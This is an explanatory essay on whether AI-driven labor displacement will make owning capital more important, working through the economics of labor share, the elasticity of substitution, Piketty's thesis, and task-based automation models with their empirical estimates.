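# Why labor displacement might make owning capital more important rather than less

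## The claim and the terms it uses

Labor displacement happens when machines take over paid tasks and people lose the income those tasks brought. Economists have argued about it since the early nineteenth century. Advanced AI has revived the debate because software and robots might take over far more human work than looms or tractors did. AGI (artificial general intelligence) often means AI that can do all or nearly all the work people do, though writers differ on whether the term includes robots. If machines do the work, income that now goes to wages could go to the machines' owners instead.

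People draw opposite advice from this prospect. Some conclude that owning capital will matter more than ever, so anyone who lives on a wage should build up savings while wages last. City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* (2026) quotes the writer Jasmine Sun describing the AI industry's version of this idea, in which people have a limited time to build wealth before their class positions are frozen. Sun added that most economists and AI experts do not expect this. Others, including Elon Musk, think money will hardly matter once AI does the work. Musk has told people not to bother saving for retirement (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*, 2026). In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that the worry about a permanent underclass is mostly misplaced,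 because even if a few oligarchs ended up with nearly everything, a little of their charity would leave everyone else very comfortable.

Both sides lean on a handful of terms from economics, and a bakery is enough to explain most of them.

### One firm and one household

Suppose a bakery sells $600,000 of bread a year and spends $200,000 on flour, power and other supplies. The remaining $400,000 is the income the bakery creates. Its six bakers earn $40,000 each, or $240,000 in total. The other $160,000 goes to the people who own the ovens, the building and the business, or who lent it money. The bakers' work is labor. Capital is everything productive that people can own, other than human work. It includes the ovens, the building, the land, the ordering software, and financial claims on such things, like shares and bonds. The labor share is the part of income that pays for work, here 60 percent,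 and the capital share is the part that goes to owners of capital, here 40 percent.

One of the bakers is 25 and has $20,000 in shares, which bring in $1,000 a year, so work provides about 98 percent of this household's income. The owners then install machines that replace three bakers, and the bakery makes as much bread as before. Wages drop to $120,000, the labor share drops to 30 percent, and the owners' part rises to $280,000, out of which they must pay for the machines. If this baker is one of the three, the household loses the $40,000 wage. Even if every firm in the country made the same switch and dividends rose in proportion, the shares would pay only $1,750 a year. The household would need $800,000 invested at a 5 percent return to replace the lost wage. Ownership would therefore matter in such a world, but saving a little more might not help most people much.

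The bakery hired six bakers because a seventh would have added less to its income than the market wage of $40,000 a year. With the ovens it had, the fifth baker added $50,000 a year and the sixth added $42,000, but a seventh would have added only $34,000 because that person would have spent half the day waiting for an oven. The extra output from one more unit of labor or capital is its marginal product, and in competitive markets what that unit earns settles close to it. Where only a few employers compete for workers, wages can stay well below it. Capital's marginal product also falls as more is added for the same number of workers. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) gives the example of a third hammer, which adds little for a person with two hands.

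An input's marginal product depends on the other inputs available. A new oven makes each baker more productive, so it tends to raise bakers' pay, but a machine that bakes without a baker has no such effect on the people it replaces. Much of the economics of AI depends on how much AI will resemble each.

Statisticians measure the labor share for whole countries in roughly the way the bakery example does. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) divides workers' pay and benefits in a period by output in that period. The Tax Foundation, a think tank, calculated that in the second quarter of 2026 compensation made up 50.4 cents of every dollar of US gross domestic income, with 41.5 cents going to wages and salaries and 8.9 cents to benefits. The BLS series for the same quarter showed 53 percent. The two figures use different definitions, and the choices are not obvious. For instance, somebody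 has to decide how much of a self-employed plumber's earnings to count as payment for work and how much as payment for the use of the van and tools. Part of the other 49.6 cents replaces machines that wear out, and part goes to governments as taxes on production, so it is not all income for the rich.

Because the labor share is a ratio, workers can lose ground relative to owners and still be better off than before. If a country's income doubles while its labor share falls from 60 to 40 percent, total pay rises by a third.

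Saving means spending less than one's income. Investing, in the everyday sense, means using savings to buy claims on capital. Banknotes in a drawer are savings, but they earn nothing and give their owner no claim on capital. Economists usually use "investment" to mean creating new capital, such as a new oven; buying an existing share only changes who owns it. The return on saving is what each saved dollar earns per year after wear and loss of value. Small differences in this return add up. Over thirty years, $10,000 grows to about $18,000 at 2 percent and to about $43,000 at 5 percent.

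The household's largest asset is human wealth, the present value of a person's future earnings from work, rather than the baker's $20,000 in shares. Present value is the sum that would produce the same payments if the person had it today, and it depends on the rate used to discount future earnings. Forty years of earning $40,000 are worth about $925,000 today at a rate of 3 percent and about $477,000 at 8 percent. The lower figure is probably nearer the truth, because pay is uncertain and nobody can sell a career or fully insure it. Huggett and Kaplan (2016) studied US data on men's earnings and found that human wealth is worth far less than those earnings discounted at the rate on safe assets. Even $477,000 is more than twenty times what the baker has in shares.

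If the baker came to believe that machines would take the job in ten years and that no other work would replace it, the present value of the baker's future wages would immediately fall from $477,000 to about $268,000, even though current pay had not changed. A 60-year-old with a house and a pension fund has much less to lose in this way, because most of their working life is over and their wealth is now mostly capital. Displacement threatens the value of future wages, which make up almost all of young people's wealth.

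### The argument in six premises

Written out, the case for saving more is a chain of six premises, and the sixth is also its conclusion.

1. AI lets capital do what labor does.
2. Capital's share of income therefore rises.
3. Pay from work falls, or stops growing with the economy.
4. The capital an ordinary saver can buy shares in the gain.
5. Owners keep their claims.
6. So a person should save more now.

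Each premise can fail on its own. Premise 1 fails if most jobs contain some part that machines cannot do, so that AI works like the oven and employers still need people. Premise 2 can fail even if machines take over many tasks, because goods that become cheap and plentiful can end up with a smaller share of total spending. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) includes such a case. In its model, as long as human thinking remains essential to production, AI's share of income rises at first and then falls, and inequality falls back toward its level before AI.

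Heads of AI companies have made some of the boldest statements on premise 3, several of which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that the price of labor "will fall toward zero". Dario Amodei of Anthropic expects comparative advantage, the tendency of people to keep work by concentrating on what they are relatively best at, to protect workers in the short term but not in the long run. These are forecasts by people who sell the technology. The economist Paul Krugman, in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (2026), expects slower wage growth, and conceivably falling real wages, without mass unemployment. He argues that this could happen even if AI replaces no one directly, because spending on data centers, which employ very few people, crowds out spending on houses and factories, which employ many more.

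Even if the first three premises hold, the saver still has to be able to buy the right assets, and much of the most promising AI capital is not for sale to the public. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models a stock market with this restriction. One group of owners holds private AI capital, while ordinary households hold public shares and earn wages. When AI suddenly improves, the dividends of public AI companies grow faster than the economy, but the households' share of total consumption still shrinks. Owning shares offsets only part of the loss, because the households' main asset is their labor, which they cannot trade.

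Premise 5 is about law and force more than economics. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, human owners can keep accumulating machines alongside a very advanced AI, provided the AI respects their property rights. *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says capital will probably matter more after AGI but doubts that today's owners will keep theirs. The post is less concerned about confiscation by force than about laws and financial arrangements so complicated that some owners lose everything through due process.

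Even if the first five premises hold, the sixth holds only if a dollar will do its owner more good later than it does now. Someone who expects to lose the only job they know may therefore have a strong reason to skip a holiday this year to save money, while someone who expects to be rich anyway has little reason to do so.

A chain of premises like this is weaker than it seems on a quick reading. If each of the first five premises had an 80% chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance that all five hold would be only about one in three. That figure is somewhat too pessimistic because the premises are not independent (premise 1 drives the next two). If any premise is false, this particular reason to save more no longer applies, though people would still have other reasons to save, such as old age and emergencies.

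### Two claims that sound like one

The claim that capital will matter more to society is different from the claim that individuals should save more, though people often confuse them. If ten families owned every robot on Earth, capital would matter enormously, but an extra $5,000 in a baker's savings account would change almost nothing. Conversely, a worker who fears a bad decade can have an excellent reason to save even if capital's share of national income never changes.

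L Rudolf L (2024) defends the first claim in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, a well-known essay from December 2024 that Alexander lists among the sources of the "permanent underclass" idea. He uses "capital" to mean factories, data centers and software, as well as the money that can pay for them. He assumes that AI does the vast majority of today's paid tasks better, faster or more cheaply than people. He argues that it is now surprisingly hard to turn money into results, because outstanding people are rare, hard to recognize, and often committed to a mission they won't give up for any salary. AI workers would have none of these drawbacks, and anyone with enough computing power could copy them, so turning money into results would be much easier.

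Most people lose their main source of influence, which is their labor. A government today has to care about a strike in an important industry, and it gains from an educated population that produces and pays taxes. Rudolf thinks both pressures weaken once machines run the economy and the army. Whoever holds a lot of capital at that point keeps a lasting advantage, and outsiders mostly lose the ways they have risen in the past, such as founding a company or making a scientific discovery. He expects prices and money to survive because even a vastly richer world has finite resources and must divide them somehow.

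He fears a static society with a fixed upper class more than he fears poverty. He notes that governments could pay everyone an income out of AI wealth, and that private giving might be enough if growth were extreme. He estimates that American billionaires' fortunes would have to double 16 times before 1 percent of that wealth could give every person on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. That would not take long if the economy doubled every few months.

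Rudolf's argument is about power, and it doesn't settle whether an individual worker should save. He did write that it raises the stakes of personal finance over the next two to ten years. But he also wrote that he would be sad if a reader took a job in quantitative finance because of it, and he urged people to do something ambitious while they still could. Many readers took the essay as advice to get rich anyway. One of them, who had used the phrase "money won't matter" before, objected that it had never meant that money would disappear, only that saving now to spend after AGI is a bad strategy. Rudolf answered that this seemed reasonable and likely correct, though not obvious. He explained that he was "not really interested in whether someone should save or not for AGI" and that opening with the slogan had probably misled people. A year later, he called the debate about individual saving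 tangential to his subject.

The most quoted case for capital's growing importance comes from a writer who leans, if anything, against the advice people take from it. Trammell and Patel do recommend accumulating capital early, but their advice is for readers who care about their place in the future distribution of wealth rather than how much they will have to spend.

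## When more capital raises the share of income going to its owners

Trammell and Patel wrote their December 2025 essay partly to assess an argument by the French economist Thomas Piketty. In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless governments redistribute heavily or a shock such as a large war intervenes. Rich families save more of their income and earn higher returns, so they end up with a growing share of all capital. But that widens the income gap only if capital earns a large share of income. Trammell and Patel point out that two firms produce most of America's carrots, yet this adds very little to income inequality because the carrot industry is so small. Piketty's prediction therefore depends on capital's share of income rising, or at least holding up, as owners accumulate more capital. Trammell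 and Patel think he was wrong about this historically, but that AI will probably make it true.

### The elasticity of substitution

Every new machine gives machine owners as a group one more machine to rent out, but it also lowers capital's marginal product, so all their machines earn slightly less. Trammell and Patel compare this to a desert where a few people own every oasis. An owner who digs another one earns more. But if they all keep digging until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls so much that they earn less in total than when they started, even though they have far more to sell.

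Which effect is larger depends on the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio of capital to labor that firms use when the relative price of the two changes by 1 percent. If wages rise 10 percent relative to the cost of machines and firms use 20 percent more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2. If they use only 5 percent more, it is 0.5.

The elasticity of substitution between capital and labor also determines how extra capital affects capital's share of income. One percent more capital per worker lowers the return on capital, relative to wages, by 1 percent divided by the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.5, the relative return falls by 2 percent, which outweighs the extra capital, so capital's share shrinks. At 2, it falls by only half a percent, so the share grows. At 1, it falls by 1 percent and the share stays the same. Economists call capital and labor complements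 when the elasticity is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

Kenneth Arrow and colleagues introduced the standard formula for an economy with a constant elasticity in 1961. With output Y, capital K and labor L, it is

Y = A × [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

Here σ is the elasticity, A is overall productivity and a is the weight on capital, a number between 0 and 1. If competition pays capital and labor their marginal products, capital's share of income is

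a × k^ρ ÷ (a × k^ρ + 1 − a),

where k is capital per worker. When σ equals 1, ρ is zero and the formula turns into the Cobb-Douglas function, in which capital's share is always a, however much capital there is.

Suppose capital's weight is one third, productivity is 1, and each worker starts with one unit of capital, so capital's share is 33 percent. Now suppose capital per worker quadruples.

| Elasticity | Capital's share afterwards | Return on each unit of capital | Owners' total income | Pay per worker |
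|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 17% | −83% | −30% | +75% |
| 1 | 33% | −60% | +59% | +59% |
| 1.5 | 44% | −43% | +127% | +43% |

At an elasticity of 0.6, owners have four times as much capital but 30 percent less income. No single family can prevent this by saving less, because its own savings barely affect the return on capital. Pay rises in all three rows because extra capital in this formula always makes workers more productive, like the bakery's new oven, rather than replacing them, like the machine that bakes without a baker.

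### Piketty's claim about the past

In Piketty's model, the value of a country's capital, measured in years of income, moves toward its saving rate divided by its growth rate. A country that saves 10 percent of its income and grows 2 percent a year ends up with capital worth five years' income. If growth slows to 1 percent, capital eventually rises to ten years' income. Raval, an economist who examined the model in a chapter on Piketty's book, explains that slower growth then raises capital's share of income if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is above 1. Piketty estimated this elasticity at 1.3 to 1.6.

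His evidence was historical. In the middle of the twentieth century, Britain and France had less capital relative to output than they had before or have now. If capital and labor were complements, scarce capital should have earned a larger share of income, but its share dipped. A defense of Piketty in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* rests on a similar point. The rate of profit stayed near 5 percent a year while the ratio of capital to output swung widely, and critics who reject his elasticity owe another explanation for that. (At a steady 5 percent, capital worth three years' income earns 15 percent of income, and capital worth six years' income earns 30 percent.)

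Piketty put less weight on the elasticity than his critics did. Equitable Growth's *Afternoon Must-Read* quotes him telling economists who insist on the standard model that an elasticity "slightly above 1" would be enough to produce recent trends. He found other causes more plausible, including the decline of labor unions and investors' freedom to play countries off against each other.

Most economists think the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor has been below 1. Trammell and Patel note that capital's share of income in the developed world has fluctuated between 20 and 40 percent while the capital stock grew many times over. If machines easily replaced workers, that stability would be a coincidence. If production requires both, spending on the two should stay roughly in proportion, like spending on left and right shoes. This argument is incomplete, because with an elasticity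 of 0.6, the growth in machines per worker should have lowered capital's share. The usual explanation is that inventions kept making each worker more productive, so the effective supply of labor grew along with the number of machines.

The direction of invention is evidence that more capital has tended to lower the share of income going to its owners. Most innovations save labor rather than capital. If an economy had a hundred workers and a thousand robots that could each do a worker's job, making the robots 1 percent more efficient would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1 percent more efficient, so inventors would concentrate on the robots. Trammell and Patel also cite a 2003 comparison by Samuel Bentolila and Gilles Saint-Paul that found that advanced countries with more capital per worker tended to have smaller capital shares.

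### Housing and depreciation

Rognlie (2015), in *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share*, used national accounts to measure capital's share of income in the G7 countries from 1948 to 2010. He subtracted depreciation, the value capital loses each year, and separated housing from other capital. Housing's contribution to capital's share rose from about 3 percentage points of income to nearly 10. The contribution of all other capital fell steeply in the 1970s and recovered only partly, so the whole long-run rise came from housing.

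He thinks owners of housing gained from scarcity rather than accumulation. Land became scarcer and building more expensive, and since people do not cut back much on housing when its price rises, they spent a larger part of their income on it. When the elasticity is below 1, owners of a scarce asset can gain a larger share of income even though owners of a plentiful one lose share.

The elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is lower net of depreciation than gross. Suppose equipment loses 5 percent of its value a year, and accumulation lowers its gross return from 10 to 8 percent. The gross return falls by a fifth, but the net return falls from 5 to 3 percent, or by two fifths. Rognlie estimates that the net elasticity is about 0.74 times the gross one, so the gross elasticity has to exceed about 1.35 before accumulation raises owners' share of net income. He also reviewed 31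 sources collected by the economist Robert Chirinko. Five put the gross elasticity above 1, but only two implied a net elasticity above 1.

Piketty's best-known idea is that the gap between the return on capital and the growth rate widens as growth slows. This requires a much higher net elasticity of substitution between capital and labor than a rising capital share does. Rognlie calculates that, with a return of 7.5 percent and growth of 2.5 percent, slower growth would widen the gap only if the net elasticity were above 3. No estimate in Chirinko's collection is that high.

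Rognlie also offers a partial explanation for the steady profit rate. In US companies between 1948 and 2013, most of the movement in capital's share came from the income left over after a normal return on equipment, buildings and land, rather than from changes in the value of those assets. He interprets this remainder as markups, the margin between prices and costs. If he is right, some of what looks like a stable return on machines comes from pricing power. But the remainder also includes any measurement errors, so this evidence is weaker than his finding on housing.

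### What researchers have estimated

Economists have been estimating the elasticity for more than sixty years without agreeing on a number. In *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020) analyzed why 2,419 estimates from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017 differ. The main reason was that the studies modeled technological change differently. After correcting for such choices, they put the long-run elasticity for the US economy between 0.45 and 0.87 and rejected a value of exactly 1.

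New technology can have the same visible effects as firms substituting machines for workers. If wages and the number of machines per worker rise together for thirty years, firms may have replaced expensive workers with machines, or new technology may have raised both. Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved in 1978 that national time series on output, inputs and input prices cannot distinguish between the two explanations. To do that, researchers need wage differences unrelated to technology.

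Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, estimated how readily manufacturers substitute capital for labor by comparing plants in the US Census of Manufactures across places with different wages. Because better local technology can also raise wages, they used only the wage differences they could trace to other causes, such as a pleasant climate that attracts workers. A plant that faced 10 percent higher wages used only about 3 to 5 percent more capital per worker, an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 to 0.5. Higher wages also raised costs less at plants that already relied more on machines, so those plants gained customers from plants that relied more on workers. Including that shift, the elasticity for manufacturing as a whole was 0.5 to 0.7.

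A few estimates are higher. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman estimated 1.25 from differences between countries in how the price of capital goods changed. This is the most serious competing estimate, but it is an outlier, and Oberfield and Raval's design deals more directly with the problem of separating technology from substitution. For the kinds of capital that economies have used so far, an elasticity below 1 is more likely.

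### How far old estimates apply to AI

These figures all describe looms, trucks, office buildings and computers together. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) argues that an economy-wide elasticity is uninformative about AI because "capital" covers too many different things. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), which models AI in developing economies, notes that Oberfield and Raval's estimates concern traditional capital rather than AI.

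Luduvice and Pinheiro, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, tried to estimate the figure for AI directly in *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity* (August 2026). Their model of the US economy treats AI capital as a separate input. It combines college-educated workers with ordinary equipment, then adds AI capital, then combines the result with the work of people without degrees. They chose the model's parameters to fit data including relative wages, labor's share and the returns on different kinds of capital.

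The estimated elasticity of substitution between AI capital and the bundle of skilled workers and equipment is about 0.89, which makes them mild complements. The elasticity between that whole bundle, including AI, and less-educated workers is about 2.7, which makes them substitutes. If the price of AI equipment halves in the model, the stock of it eventually grows by 89 percent. The stock would have to double to keep spending on AI constant, so the share of income going to owners of AI capital falls slightly, while total output rises by about 1 percent.

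This is the best available evidence that AI is not yet a strong substitute for skilled work across the economy, but it is weak evidence about the future. The estimate needs long data series, which do not exist for AI chips, so Luduvice and Pinheiro used data on computers and peripherals in general instead. Conditions specific to AI enter only from 2013, and AI's weight within the bundle is about 2.4 percent. Their model also leaves out direct competition between AI and people without degrees.

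Past estimates carry some information about new technology. American factories adopted computers and robots on a large scale between 1972 and 2007, and Oberfield and Raval found that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor fell slightly over that time. Anyone who expects AI to raise it has to explain why AI differs from those machines. But Oberfield and Raval also attribute a decline of about 20 percentage points in labor's share of manufacturing income between 1970 and 2010 to technical change that favored capital over labor, although the elasticity stayed below 1. Owners' share can therefore grow even when capital does not easily replace labor, if inventions keep shifting work toward machines.

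Their method also suggests one way for AI to break the pattern. In its simplest version, an industry's elasticity is a weighted average of the elasticity inside each plant and how readily customers switch between plants. The weight on customers grows as plants become more different. If some firms used only machines and others only people, all substitution would happen through customers. Suppose the elasticity inside firms is 0.4 and the customers' elasticity is 4. The average passes 1 once the weight on customers reaches about one sixth. New firms that run almost entirely on AI could thus make capital a substitute for labor even if no existing firm changed how it works.

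Trammell and Patel's case for the future does not rest on any estimate. They define full automation as the point at which machines can make every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and capital is abundant. People could still work then, perhaps for very high pay, but production would no longer need them. Full automation could include restaurants with human waiters, provided that enough diners regard restaurants with robots as a fair alternative. The outcome therefore depends on what customers will accept as well as what machines can do. If customers instead shift their spending toward what only people can provide, labor stays a bottleneck and capital's share need not keep rising.

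### A rising share and a share of 100 percent

Once labor is no longer a bottleneck, Trammell and Patel write, the share of income going to the owners of robots will rise to 1, meaning all of it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, thinks their conclusion about inequality obviously follows if one grants all their premises, and objects to the premises they leave unstated, such as that people rather than AI systems will go on owning the capital. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects to the economics. (He also opposes their proposed tax on capital, which he expects to lower wages.)

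Albrecht, an economist, finds it plausible that AI will make it easier to substitute capital for labor and that capital's share of income will rise. He doubts it will reach 100 percent, because labor's share can fall to zero in only two ways. Machines could be perfect substitutes for people (an infinite elasticity of substitution), so that nobody has a comparative advantage in anything. Or people could keep earning something while capital grows without limit and their pay becomes a negligible share of income.

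Albrecht sketches three scenarios. In the historical one, capital and labor are complements, returns fall as capital accumulates, and capital's share of income stays around 30 to 40 percent. In the transition scenario, capital easily substitutes for labor and its share climbs to perhaps 50 to 70 percent, but accumulation still stops eventually. Accumulation continues forever only in the zero-labor scenario. Albrecht objects that Trammell and Patel skip the transition, where he expects the economy to spend a lot of time even if it is heading for zero labor.

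Whether accumulation stops depends on how low the return on capital can go. With an elasticity below 1, capital's marginal product falls toward zero as capital piles up. Above 1, it falls only to a floor, because machines can keep producing something without more workers. In the constant-elasticity formula the floor is

A × a^(σ/(σ−1)).

If capital's weight in production is one third and productivity is 1, the annual return on capital before depreciation stays above about 4 percent when the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 1.5, and above about 19 percent when it is 3, however much capital accumulates.

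People keep adding capital only while it earns enough to cover its loss of value and the return they want for waiting. Suppose machines lose 5 percent of their value a year and savers want a 4 percent return, so capital must earn at least 9 percent. At an elasticity of 1.5, returns fall below 9 percent once each worker has about 46 times as much capital as at the start. Accumulation then stops, with capital's share at about 64 percent, as in Albrecht's transition. At an elasticity of 3, returns never fall to 9 percent, so accumulation continues and capital's share approaches 100 percent.

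In such an economy, capital could also sustain growth by itself, and each improvement in productivity would permanently raise both the floor and the growth rate. Trammell and Patel use this as evidence against Piketty, since growth in the richest countries has been roughly steady for centuries rather than accelerating. That steady growth is good evidence that the floor has been below the hurdle, but it does not distinguish an elasticity of 0.6 from one of 1.5, because neither would have produced runaway growth with the floor that low.

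These numbers depend on productivity as well as the elasticity. Setting productivity to 1 means that the economy starts with capital worth one year's output, but Luduvice and Pinheiro use a ratio of 2.35 for the United States. If the economy starts from that ratio with the same capital share, the floors drop to about 1.6 and 8 percent, and even the economy with an elasticity of 3 falls just short of unlimited accumulation. Ten percent more productivity would make its accumulation unlimited again.

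### Obsolescence, land and energy

AI equipment may lose value much faster than 5 percent a year. Trammell and Patel cite a finding of 30 percent for graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, and Luduvice and Pinheiro assume 15.6 percent for AI capital. If equipment loses 20 percent a year and savers still want 4 percent, capital must return 24 percent before depreciation for them to keep accumulating it. The economy with an elasticity of 3, where that return never falls below 19 percent, then stops accumulating too, once capital per worker reaches about seven times its starting level.

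Capital's share in that economy also ends at about 64 percent, but most of it goes to replacing worn-out equipment. After depreciation, owners keep only about 23 percent of income, up from 17 percent at the start. Rognlie makes the same point with short-lived software, which can take a large part of an industry's gross income but leave the software's owners with little.

Albrecht considers obsolescence the biggest obstacle to the scenario in which robots build robots. The progress that makes AI a better substitute for people also makes last year's AI worthless sooner, so the return investors need rises along with the minimum return that capital earns. But his argument gives too little weight to why a machine loses its value. A machine that wears out has to be replaced at full cost, whereas a machine becomes obsolete because a new one does the same work for less money, which makes further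 accumulation cheaper.

In the example, a unit of capital that costs $1 must earn 24 cents this year. If the 20 percent loss comes entirely from cheaper successors, the same unit costs 80 cents next year and must earn only about 19 cents, which equals the floor. The year after, it must earn only about 15 cents, so accumulation resumes. Obsolescence therefore prevents unlimited accumulation only if prices eventually stop falling. Luduvice and Pinheiro estimate that the quality-adjusted price of AI hardware fell by about 27 percent a year between 2013 and 2024.

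Albrecht notes that robots that build robots might also mine their own materials and generate their own power, leaving fewer shortages to lower returns, or make new capital cheaper to install. Each of these makes unlimited accumulation more likely, but the return must still clear the hurdle however much capital there is. A single shortage that machines cannot get around, most obviously of land or energy, is enough to stop accumulation.

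That limit may be very far away. Trammell and Patel put the share of income that pays for natural resources, excluding urban land, at about 5 percent. If that share stayed constant as capital grew, each doubling of the capital stock would lower the return by only about 3 percent. A fall from 19 to 9 percent would take about 22 doublings, roughly a four-million-fold increase in capital. The limit comes much sooner if machines cannot run on less land and energy, because then the resource share rises. Trammell and Patel presume that it would eventually approach 100 percent, in a world full of solar panels and robot factories. That would stop the accumulation of machines but do little for people who live on wages, because the income from scarce land goes to its owners.

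## How automating tasks moves income from workers to owners

Inventions that let machines take over people's work can raise owners' share of income even when adding more existing machines would lower it. Krugman (2026), in *Technology, Capital and Skills*, recalls that in 1819 the economist David Ricardo dismissed the worry that industrialization would hurt workers. By 1821 Ricardo had decided that replacing labor with machinery was "often very injurious" to them, because strong enough labor-replacing change can lower wages while total output grows. Economists still disagree about whether that happened in early industrial Britain, partly because the data are poor.

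Many economists now study the question with a task-based model, which Joseph Zeira proposed in 1998 and Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo later developed.

### The boundary between people and machines

In a task-based model, firms make things by completing many tasks, each done by a person or a machine. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) uses the example of a shirt, which requires design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting, marketing, transport and sales.

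Firms give each task to a worker or a machine, whichever does it for less. Suppose a worker costs $30 an hour and packs 60 boxes, while a machine costs $12 an hour and packs 40. The worker costs 50 cents a box and the machine 30 cents, so the firm uses the machine even though it is slower. For some other tasks, no machine exists. If we rank all tasks by how well people do them compared with machines, people do the tasks above some point in the ranking and machines do the rest. Automation moves that point up, so machines do more of the tasks.

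Acemoglu and Restrepo fit this into the constant-elasticity formula by letting inventions change its weights. In their version, the weight on labor is roughly the share of tasks that people do, so it falls whenever machines take over a task. Labor's share of income is

1 ÷ (1 + (1 − g)/g × (r/w)^(1−σ)),

where g is labor's weight, w and r are the costs of labor and capital per unit of work they do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. At given costs, a lower g means a lower labor share, whatever σ is. That is how owners' share of manufacturing income could rise in the United States while the elasticity stayed below 1. Making an existing machine better is different, because it changes r but leaves g alone. Acemoglu and Restrepo put σ at 0.8, close enough to 1 that they expect such improvements to move labor's share very little.

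The arithmetic is simplest when σ is 1, because customers then spend equally on every task and labor's share doesn't depend on costs. Suppose people do 60 of 100 tasks, so labor's share is 60 percent. If machines take over 10 of those tasks, labor's share falls to 50 percent. The average wage is labor's share multiplied by output per worker, so it rises only if output per worker grows by more than 20 percent.

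Acemoglu and Restrepo call the loss of the ten tasks the displacement effect. Automation also has a productivity effect. Production gets cheaper, so people can buy more, and some of the extra spending goes to the 50 tasks that people still do. This can raise wages, but in the example it cannot bring labor's share back to 60 percent. New tasks in which people outperform machines can, and Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect. Software, for example, took over some office work but also created jobs for programmers, database designers and computer security staff. If people take on ten new tasks of this kind, they do 60 of 110 tasks and labor's share recovers to about 55 percent.

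### Why machines that barely save money are worse for wages

The productivity effect is only as large as the money the machines save. A machine that is only slightly cheaper than a person still displaces the person, but it leaves little extra income to spend on other people's work. Acemoglu and Restrepo call these "so-so technologies" and think they threaten wages more than highly productive ones do. They give the example of automated customer service, which replaced many human agents but is considered poor by most people.

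The table below shows this calculation for the ten tasks. The machine's cost is relative to the worker's, at the prices before automation. The total amount of capital stays the same in the second and third columns, while in the last column it has grown until its return is back to its original level.

| Machine's cost | Output per worker, capital fixed | Average wage, capital fixed | Average wage after capital grows |
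|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the worker's | +3% | −14% | +11% |
| 25% | +13% | −6% | +32% |
| 10% | +23% | +3% | +58% |

With capital fixed, automating the ten tasks spreads the same machines over 50 tasks instead of 40, while the workers who did 60 tasks crowd into the remaining 50. Wages fall unless the new machines cost less than about 13 percent of what the workers cost, and many profitable machines would cost more than that.

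The last column qualifies the argument about so-so technologies. Once enough new capital arrives to bring its return back down, even the worst machine in the table raises the average wage. Workers still gain less than owners do, because labor's share is 50 percent in every row. Whether this happens depends on how readily people save. Benjamin Moll, Lukasz Rachel and Restrepo have argued that savers want a higher return before they will hold more capital, in which case wages end up below the last column. Even if the average wage rises, someone who spent twenty years learning one of the ten tasks may never get back to their old pay.

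The same machine can help workers in one country and hurt them in another, because the saving depends on the wage. Where labor is scarce and expensive, automation saves more and tends to raise the demand for labor. Acemoglu and Restrepo think this may be why automation seems to have had better effects in Germany, Japan and South Korea, whose workforces are aging quickly, than in the United States.

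### What automation did to pay in the United States

The mechanization of American farming shows all of these effects at once. Between about 1850 and 1870, horse-powered reapers and harvesters replaced manual work, and labor's share of farm income fell from 33 to 17 percent. Farming made up about a third of the economy, so this could have hurt workers badly. But spending and jobs moved to industry, where labor's share was much larger and grew from 47 percent in 1850 to 55 percent by 1890 as factories created new kinds of work.

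To see whether new tasks have kept up since the Second World War, Acemoglu and Restrepo examined labor's share in 43 private industries from 1947 to 1987 and in 61 from 1987 to 2017. They estimated how much of each change came from firms responding to changes in wages and the cost of capital, and attributed the rest to tasks moving between people and machines. They counted falls in labor's share that costs didn't explain as displacement, and unexplained rises as reinstatement. The table shows how much each contributed to the growth of total pay per person.

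| Percent per year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | +2.4 | +1.54 |
| Displacement | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| New tasks | +0.47 | +0.35 |
| Growth of total pay per person | +2.5 | +1.33 |

Before 1987, people gained new tasks about as fast as they lost old ones. After that, displacement sped up and new tasks came more slowly, and over thirty years the difference lowered the demand for labor by about 10 percent. But slower productivity growth hurt workers more than the shift in tasks did. This suggests that mediocre machines explain weak pay better than excellent ones, which should have raised productivity.

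This method is weak because it measures displacement as a residual. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume competitive markets, so the method attributes to automation anything else that lowers an industry's labor share, such as firms merging, raising prices and holding down pay. They found that their estimates agree with separate measures of automation and new tasks across industries, which is better evidence for the direction of the effects than for their size. If an industry automates some tasks and creates others within the same five years, the effects partly cancel and the method understates both.

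Researchers at the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that focuses on low- and middle-income workers, think economists blame technology for too much. In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, Bivens and Zipperer (2024) argue that employers' excessive power is the real cause of rising inequality and weak wage growth. In 2017, Bivens and his colleague Lawrence Mishel criticized press coverage of an Acemoglu and Restrepo study of industrial robots. They pointed out that automation has not historically raised overall joblessness, and blamed weak pay on policy choices about globalization, collective bargaining, labor standards and unemployment.

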